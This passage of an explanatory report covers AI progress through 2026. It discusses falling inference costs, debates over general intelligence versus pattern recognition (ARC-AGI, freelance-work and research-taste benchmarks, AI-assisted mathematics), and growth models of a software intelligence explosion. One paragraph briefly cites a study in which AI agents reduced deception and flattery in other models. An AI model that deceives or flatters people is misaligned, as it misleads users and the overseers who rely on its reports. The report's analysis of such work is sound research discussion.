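The totals differ by a factor of two, but the software component is almost the same on both tests. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 70% of the fall for science and 48% for mathematics. The similarity may be partly luck, since the 90% confidence intervals are about 1.5- to 7-fold and 1.4- to 8-fold. The result also depends on restricting the sample to cost-efficient models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model they had, the software component fell to 1.9-fold for mathematics and disappeared for science. They argue that many developers had goals other than a cheap score, such as speed. The threefold rate therefore describes the best available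 software for doing these tests cheaply, and the typical model may have improved much less.

The software component includes everything except chips and competition. Distillation probably plays a large part, since a small model that imitates a large one is much cheaper to run. Many of the cheapest open-weight models at medium and high performance levels were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, while conventional models remained cheaper at the lowest levels. Companies have also improved the programs that run the models. For example, a server can process many users' requests together, so it doesn't have to fetch the model's parameters from memory separately for each one.

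Distillation mainly reproduces abilities that larger models already have, so a rapid fall in price is good evidence that software is becoming more efficient but much weaker evidence that it is becoming more intelligent.

### Cheaper answers, dearer work

The fall in price is also much smaller by another measure. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and used a statistical model of benchmark scores to adjust it for quality. The adjusted price about halved each year over 2025 and 2026. Roodman followed the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu's index reflects prices across the market, including those of models that better and cheaper ones had overtaken.

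Zhu's estimate of how fast quality is getting cheaper depends heavily on how far apart the benchmarks place the models, not only on how they rank them. When he dropped benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data, the ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the yearly rate of price change, on a logarithmic scale, moved by two thirds of its original size.

Zhu finds that the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens for each task, which cancelled out the fall in the price per token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks grew 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Epoch AI explains that harder tasks often take more steps, so a model has to produce longer outputs. Developers and users have used the savings from better software, along with much more hardware, for work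 that earlier models couldn't do.

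## Is general intelligence improving, or only pattern recognition?

Takeoff arguments depend on machines getting better at thinking in general, including at tasks nobody prepared them for. AI's most famous successes of the 2010s were programs that labelled photographs, transcribed speech and won board games. Developers built them using deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Sceptics have long objected that these were advances in pattern recognition, which means matching a new case to many similar old ones. They argued that even steep improvement in these skills was not evidence of progress in reasoning or understanding.

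### Marcus, Davis and AlphaGo

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *The New Yorker* in 2012 that deep learning was important work but only part of what an intelligent machine would need, because it had no obvious way to represent cause and effect or to draw logical inferences. In his view, improvements in deep learning would not necessarily lead to such a machine.

His frequent co-author Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who studies common sense, helped design a test of what was missing, the Winograd Schema Challenge. It uses sentences such as "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A reader knows that "it" refers to the table, and that "it" would refer to the ball if the last word were "steel". The designers thought a program would need to know something about balls, tables and materials to get such sentences right.

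In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus collected evidence that trained networks were brittle. One program had learned to play the arcade game Breakout very well, but it failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly higher on the screen, a change that a person who understood the game would hardly have noticed.

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is the clearest example of rapid improvement in one narrow skill. DeepMind rated the version that beat the European champion in October 2015 at 3,144 Elo points, and AlphaGo Zero, from two years later, at 5,185. That gap implies odds of more than 100,000 to 1 that the newer version would beat the older one, so the odds doubled about every six weeks. But no version of AlphaGo could play chess. When DeepMind later applied the same training method to chess, it had to train a separate network.

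The Winograd test supported the sceptics less well, because by 2019 language models were getting more than 90% of it right. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Davis, Marcus and three colleagues accepted that machines could pass the test, but thought they still lacked much of the common sense it was meant to measure. Arguments of this kind are hard to settle without a definition of intelligence that a narrow skill can't satisfy.

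### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed such a definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, not skill itself, because developers can produce almost any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same chess rating, the first after 100 games and the second after 10 million. The first is far more intelligent by this definition.

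In simplified form, Chollet's measure is an average over the tasks that a system learns to do:

intelligence = average of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

The difficulty of generalising is high when a task differs a lot from anything the system has practised. Chollet defined all three quantities as amounts of information, so the measure has a true zero and could in principle show exponential growth. But nobody can calculate it, because the quantities depend on the length of the shortest possible program for a task, which no general method can find. AlphaGo Zero would still clearly score poorly, because it played 29 million games against itself, far more than a person could play in a lifetime.

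Chollet's practical substitute was a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old rules shouldn't help.

AI did poorly on the puzzles for years. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper from the organisation that now runs the tests, reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores rose sharply when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, though models trained only to predict text still did poorly in March 2026. The foundation replaced the puzzles in March 2025 with a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. People take about five minutes to solve each of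 these, compared with 30 seconds for the originals.

The best contest entry of 2025 solved 24% of the harder puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A year later, the winner solved 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The best commercial model, GPT-6.2, scores 95.8% (ARC Prize, *Results*).

A high score may partly reflect practice. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its answers automatically and train it on the correct solutions. The foundation believes that this happened with both sets, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly named in its reasoning the colours that the puzzle's numbers stood for, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, solved 36% of ARC-AGI-2 on the contest's public leaderboard.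 A model that small has hardly any general knowledge, so at least a third of those puzzles seem to need nothing like general intelligence.

### Games without instructions

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to make practice less useful. It consists of simple games on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

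The scoring follows Chollet's idea of efficiency. Each action gives the player some experience of the game, so a player who needs fewer actions has learned from less:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level. If it is 10, a model that needs 20 actions scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A model scores zero on any level it doesn't finish.

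The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games. That means at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, so an average person would score lower. The best AI model at launch scored 0.5%.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
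| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

A harness is the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model saves, while the provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The adapter grew out of a dispute in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, yet it did badly at games that untrained people can finish. OpenAI blamed the test conditions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize replied that identical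 conditions made the comparison fair, but it now publishes scores from both the standard harness and the adapter.

Other harnesses raise scores by adding human ideas about how to play. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan their moves. Scores reached about 99% on the easier public games without any change to the models. So the models of July already had much of the necessary ability, but the people who designed the harness supplied the strategy. Such help doesn't always carry over to new games. In the foundation's trials, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

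GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to explain away because the provider adapter contains no advice about the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The model invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan. ARC Prize had expected even an AI able to finish the games to need far more exploration than people do, and acknowledged that this had not happened.

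By Chollet's full definition, though, the comparison flatters the model. The score counts only experience inside the game, while the definition also counts everything the system brought with it. The model brought the results of an enormous training run, which may have included similar games. The score also ignores how much the model thinks between moves. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. (More thinking doesn't always cost more. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost $26,000 at its highest reasoning setting and $50,000 with reasoning turned off, for a much lower score.)

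Cheap systems are catching up. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 75.6% on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card. Frieder attributes the score to many separate design and training choices, so a good deal of human engineering for these particular tests went into it.

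The rise from 0.5% to 81% in eight months has no meaningful doubling time because the score is capped. ARC Prize describes an almost binary pattern in which a model either fails to understand a game or plays it about as efficiently as people do. A modest improvement that lets a model understand the games would therefore produce a huge jump in its score. ARC Prize does not call GPT-6 Astra a general intelligence. The test's games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize is preparing a fourth test, for early 2027, of whether AI can come up with new ideas.

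### Do abilities rise together?

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which we would not expect if they were only collecting separate tricks. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, 2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests, including reasoning, reading and mathematics, and found that a single general factor captured much of the difference between models. Lewis compares this factor to *g*, which psychologists use to summarise how people's results on many mental tests go together.

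The common factor also predicts results on tests that were not used to estimate it. Ho and colleagues found that a model's score on their combined index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, more than most individual benchmarks did. Models also seem to specialise somewhat. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding test and worse at working out where photographs were taken, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

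But a common factor doesn't prove that a single underlying intelligence exists. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out over a century ago that many unrelated abilities could produce the same pattern. Suppose there are 100 small, independent skills of equal importance, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.6. A statistician would find a general factor even though no general ability exists.

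Something similar could easily happen in AI. Ten times as much training text contains more law, chemistry and code, so a model trained on it could improve on tests of all three even if it learned each subject separately. The factor also describes only the tests that went into the analysis, and most of those have definite answers. It does rule out the AlphaGo pattern, in which a program improves enormously at one thing and not at all at anything else. A new language model usually improves at many things at once, whether or not those improvements share a cause.

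### Paid work

Freelance work is a better test of breadth, because clients did not design it for AI. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. People judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reached about 21%.

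The success rate grew more than 16-fold in about a year, doubling roughly every three months, though measurements from only two dates can't show that the growth was exponential. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has only improved at pattern recognition in a few narrow areas, because the projects are varied and often take people many hours, and a program can't grade most of them.

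Hong found that Fable 5.2 fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, as did five other models. The reason may be that an employee has to know a great deal that nobody writes down, while a freelance project comes with a written brief and the necessary files.

### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a hard test of the claim that AI can only match new cases to old ones, because nobody has written down the answers. Three results from 2026 stand out.

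In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A large square grid with unit spacing has nearly two such pairs per point, and Erdős conjectured that even in the best arrangements, the number of pairs grows barely faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

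The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns formulas that use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. It states that if such a formula changes every small volume by the same factor, another formula of the same kind can reverse it. By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample, which shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

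Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. It was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Faisal mentions the proof alongside OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow.

A sceptic could argue, perhaps with some truth, that the models recombined techniques from their training data and tried more combinations than any person could. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize organisers describe the year's AI as able to work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. But if Tao is right about the Jacobian counterexample, trying combinations blindly would not have found it, so something had to pick out the promising ones. Human mathematicians also build most proofs from existing techniques, and they had failed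 to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. If recombination can produce a proof, it is a much more powerful ability than the sceptic assumes.

The results are weaker evidence that AI can form new concepts or choose worthwhile questions. People had posed all three problems precisely long before any AI worked on them, and mathematicians can check a proof or a counterexample. Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof also makes it hard to say how much of the reasoning was Claude's. Like the 3-SAT algorithm, the results can't be plotted on a growth curve, because nobody has a unit for measuring the difficulty of an open problem.

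In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to using such problems as a yardstick at all. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), they accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

This is mainly an argument about what mathematics is for, and it would hold even if AI reasoned perfectly, but it also matters for measurement. When people solved a famous problem, they usually had to understand something new first, so a solved problem was good evidence of new understanding. It is weaker evidence when a computer does the work. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, and many mathematicians complained that it taught them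 little. A count of solved problems could therefore grow much faster than mathematical understanding.

### Where judgment lags

Progress has been less impressive on work that can't be checked automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics and might not extend to other tasks. One explanation is that reasoning training works best on problems with checkable answers.

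METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI evaluations, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but said that much more work was needed. Kinniment and colleagues found, however, that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

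*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests the ability to tell a good research proposal from a poor one, an important skill in science. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

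The task was to pick the proposal the researchers preferred, so guessing would give 50%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the leading models on other tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models also scored near chance and one scored below it.

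AI systems did much better on measurable problems in the same field. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in other models, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks can measure. The agents proposed their own training methods and data, and the best methods substantially reduced the failures. The agents could try an idea, see the score and try again, which a model judging a proposal on TASTE cannot do.

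TASTE is a noisy test, though. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5's true rate could be 50% or 70%. The answers counted as right are also opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. One reader commenting on *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test would detect a sudden leap to human level, but it could easily miss a year of gradual improvement.

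It is therefore hard to compare rates of progress on the two kinds of work. On checkable work, the evidence of rapid improvement is overwhelming. On uncheckable work, the Remote Labor Index shows rapid improvement, TASTE shows none, and METR found some improvement from a low level. These results may differ because clients largely agree on what makes a good animation or building plan, so developers can collect consistent ratings and train on them even though no program can mark the work. Experts agree much less about which research idea is worth a year's work. This would mean that AI lags most where people can't supply a reliable standard to learn from, but three measures are too few to be confident in this explanation.

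Everyday use suggests a similar gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants it to do.

Marcus and Davis's objection in the 2010s was reasonable for the programs of the time, but it does not describe the models of 2026. AlphaGo could only play Go, whereas a single model such as Fable 5.2 can write software, learn an unfamiliar game and match professionals on two in five freelance projects. Whether or not the model does this by pattern recognition, sceptics thought pattern recognition would never produce such results.

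A narrower version of the objection still holds. The steepest curves come from tasks with a clear standard of success, so they may overstate how fast AI is improving at deciding what is worth doing. And although AI has become much broader, nobody has measured its breadth, or its efficiency at learning new skills, on a scale that would show whether either doubles at regular intervals.

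## Would exponential software progress lead to an intelligence explosion?

Exponential growth alone would not produce an intelligence explosion, because its doubling time is constant and an explosion requires one that shrinks. Ed Felten illustrated this in a 2018 essay for Princeton CITP with a savings account that pays 1% a year. The balance grows exponentially, but the owner never experiences a "wealth explosion". Even a much higher growth rate may not be enough. Computing power grew by about 60% a year for decades, roughly ten-billion-fold in total, and Felten thought this had mattered a great deal without fundamentally changing human life.

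The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Felten doubted this because exponential growth in computing power and in the performance of algorithms had raised chess ratings in a nearly straight line. If designing machines is like chess, doubling a machine's intelligence adds only a fixed amount to the speed at which it improves its successors, and intelligence grows barely faster than a straight line.

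Felten found this plausible but did not claim to know it. The analogy also depends on the scale used to measure progress, since the odds of winning at chess rose exponentially over the same years. An explosion depends on how much each improvement in AI helps researchers, human or artificial, make the next one.

### The growth model and its threshold

Economists have a standard model for this question, which Charles Jones developed in 1995 to explain technological growth. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes how forecasters have adapted it to AI. They assume that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips, and write A for the efficiency of the software. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The model then gives

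growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant that depends partly on the number of chips. λ (lambda) measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth that a given workforce can achieve by about 30%.

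Each doubling of A therefore speeds up growth by enlarging the workforce and slows it by using up the easier ideas. The table shows which effect is larger after five doublings, when A is 32 times its starting value, if the first doubling took six months.

| λ − β | Growth rate compared with the start | Length of the sixth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.35 times | 17 months |
| 0 | the same | 6 months |
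| +0.3 | 2.8 times | 2 months |

Only the middle row shows exponential growth, and it requires λ and β to be exactly equal. In this model, automating AI research would therefore almost certainly make progress speed up or slow down rather than stay at a steady exponential rate.

In the bottom row the doublings shorten so quickly that A becomes infinite after about 32 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Growth would run into some limit first, so the model must have stopped being accurate by then.

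Ord also points out that A measures efficiency, so the model describes a runaway increase in the number of AI researchers, not in the intelligence of each one. He calls this an efficiency explosion. The model may understate what could happen, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent, but nobody using this version of the model has included that process.

### Why estimates fall on both sides of 1

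Researchers usually combine the two parameters into one, the returns to research, r = λ/β. This is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

This makes it possible to estimate r before AI does all the research. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the first rate divided by the second, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose software became 2.5 times as efficient every year. If research effort had to grow 1.5-fold a year to achieve that, r is about 2.3, and automation would lead to an explosion. If it had to grow fourfold a year, r is about 0.7, and progress would slow down. A graph of software progress would look the same in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from past exponential progress whether an explosion would follow.

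Tadepalli collected published estimates of r, including one from Erdil and colleagues' study of computer chess, one for image recognition from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), and two from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
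|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Tadepalli | AI models at a fixed level of performance | 1.1 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but only one range excludes values below it. The estimates are uncertain mainly because nobody knows how fast software is improving. Tadepalli estimates that the research workforce at leading companies has been growing about 2.36-fold a year. With that figure, twofold yearly software progress gives an r of 0.8, threefold gives 1.3, and Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold gives 2.7. Ho argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that some analyses of an intelligence explosion rely on overly conservative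 estimates.

The result also depends on what counts as research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts the compute that companies use for experiments as well as their staff, and assumes that the total has grown threefold a year. If software also improves threefold a year, r is exactly 1. Most of the data concern the compute needed to train AI, but an automated workforce grows when AI needs less compute to run.

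A small difference in r would have large consequences. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. AI would then advance as far in five weeks as it now does in a year.

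### The case for a software intelligence explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the case for an intelligence explosion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. In 2025 the chips that trained a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, and Eth and Davidson expected this number to reach many millions within a few years. The research workforce would therefore jump once AI could do all of AI research. They put software's doubling time at about six months and guessed that it might then fall to a month or two.

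To show what could happen next, they imagine a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. The table compares two cases, one where each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last and one where it needs only 1.5 times as many.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Time taken | Papers needed (rising by half) | Time taken |
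|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the second, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and the time per doubling would shrink to zero after eight months.

Eth and Davidson used studies of several fields to estimate that r for AI software is roughly 1 to 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because past progress benefited from growing hardware, which an explosion on fixed hardware would lack. They concluded that an explosion was fairly likely, but they were not confident of it. The upper part of their range depends heavily on judgment. They raised the measured values by up to a factor of two because the studies leave out improvements such as post-training, and perhaps by up to another factor of two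 because they miss new abilities.

They also showed that progress could be very fast even if r is below 1 and there is no explosion. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes around 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. Davidson and Houlden later estimated a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year.

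### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that its proponents assume too much about growth. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to support the claim. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. Most proponents therefore assume something faster than exponential growth. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

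Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that a period of fast growth is not enough. The world's population had been growing faster and faster when a well-known model in 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and by 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at about 11 billion.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they approved less than one. Moore's law continued only because companies put far more money and people into semiconductor research, whose productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

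The growth model already allows for this through β. The chip example even supports the other side. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings, and an 18-fold increase in research effort is about four, so each doubling of effort produced roughly five doublings in the capacity of chips. Eth and Davidson cite similar figures for hardware, between 5 and 7. Research on chips became much harder, but its returns were still far above 1. (Chips did not explode because they could not do the research themselves.)

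Thorstad's point about sustained growth is harder to answer. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches physical limits, but argue that the first AI able to automate research need not be near those limits. This is because humans are probably only the first species clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible, and such an AI will probably need orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up. Their argument suggests that software could still improve a lot, but it doesn't show that r would stay above 1 for most of that improvement. The population example can also support either side, because the acceleration ended but lasted a very long time. Ord notes that, according to the economist Michael Kremer, population growth sped up considerably over the last million years.

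Another gap is that Thorstad attacks a claim about general intelligence, while the estimates of r mostly concern efficiency. An r above 1 would be evidence for an enormous workforce of AI researchers about as able as people. Whether that workforce could create something a thousand times more intelligent is a separate question, and it is unclear what "a thousand times" would mean.

### Cheaper researchers and better researchers

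Tadepalli thinks that using a single r ignores an important distinction between the number of researchers and their quality. The standard model treats many weak researchers as a substitute for one excellent researcher. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His alternative tracks two quantities. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

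If AI could do half of the tasks in AI research and became so cheap that its labour was unlimited, people would still have to do the other half. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, total research output would then rise about sixfold and stop rising. If AI instead learned to do nearly every task but got no cheaper to run, a company would have to spread the same computing power over more tasks. Its AI workforce wouldn't grow, while new ideas would keep getting harder to find.

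Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both must be above 1 for an intelligence explosion. The capability figure is based on METR's time horizons. He uses the lengths of METR's tasks as a guide to research work, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of cases. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not.

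He warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion. The more useful result is that the outcome depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. None of the cases in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The capability estimate may also be less reliable than it looks, because it assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, which isn't true of real models, and because METR's tasks are easier to check than much research work.

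Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration while people still do much of the work. They find that this would require a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to make research about 15% more productive. In their model, 15% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient than they would otherwise be. That raises the index by about one more point, so the cycle can repeat without weakening.

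Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain in research output since early 2025 has been at most about 9% per point, even with a very generous figure for how much AI speeds up Anthropic's engineers. At that rate, each point leads to only a little more than half a point more, so the effect dies away. The feedback loop seems to be getting stronger, because recent models help with research much more than early ones did. But the researchers have almost no direct data on how research output responds to a better model, so the 9% figure is only a rough check.

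They also describe an acceleration that could stay limited to certain kinds of work. For the loop to work, AI only has to get better at improving algorithms, which often involves tasks with a clear score. It could improve rapidly at these while improving slowly at less measurable work. The loop could also stall partway. If training has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Further gains then depend on the other stage.

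### Experiments, training time and coordination

The simple model counts only labour, but AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Eth and Davidson argue that better software reduces the compute an experiment needs. If an experiment requires a model about as good as GPT-3, for example, and software becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments. Better software doesn't increase the number of experiments if each has to be nearly as large as the company's biggest training run. If each one uses a hundredth of the company's compute, the company can run 100 at a time, however good its software is.

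Whether software progress could cause an intelligence explosion depends a lot on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure whether many small experiments could replace large ones, because some algorithms work only at large scale. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to.

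Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some models. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If software became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time.

Ord shows that repeated self-improvement can produce infinite ability in a finite time only if the cycles shrink towards zero length. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined computers taking over the research behind Moore's law. If the first doubling in speed took two years, the faster computers would finish the next in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on, and speed would become infinite after four years. But if every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into any finite period, so ability can't become infinite in that period,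 however much each cycle adds.

Even with a minimum training time, growth could be much faster than exponential. Suppose an AI system starts with an ability of 2, and each generation squares the ability of the last. If each generation takes three months, ability reaches about 4 billion after five generations, or 15 months. A minimum training time therefore prevents ability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but still allows what most people would call an explosion.

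The economist Phil Trammell (2026) raises a different problem in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. The usual models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. If λ is 0.6, a workforce a million times larger makes progress about 4,000 times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes by hiring more of today's engineers, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, often one after another.

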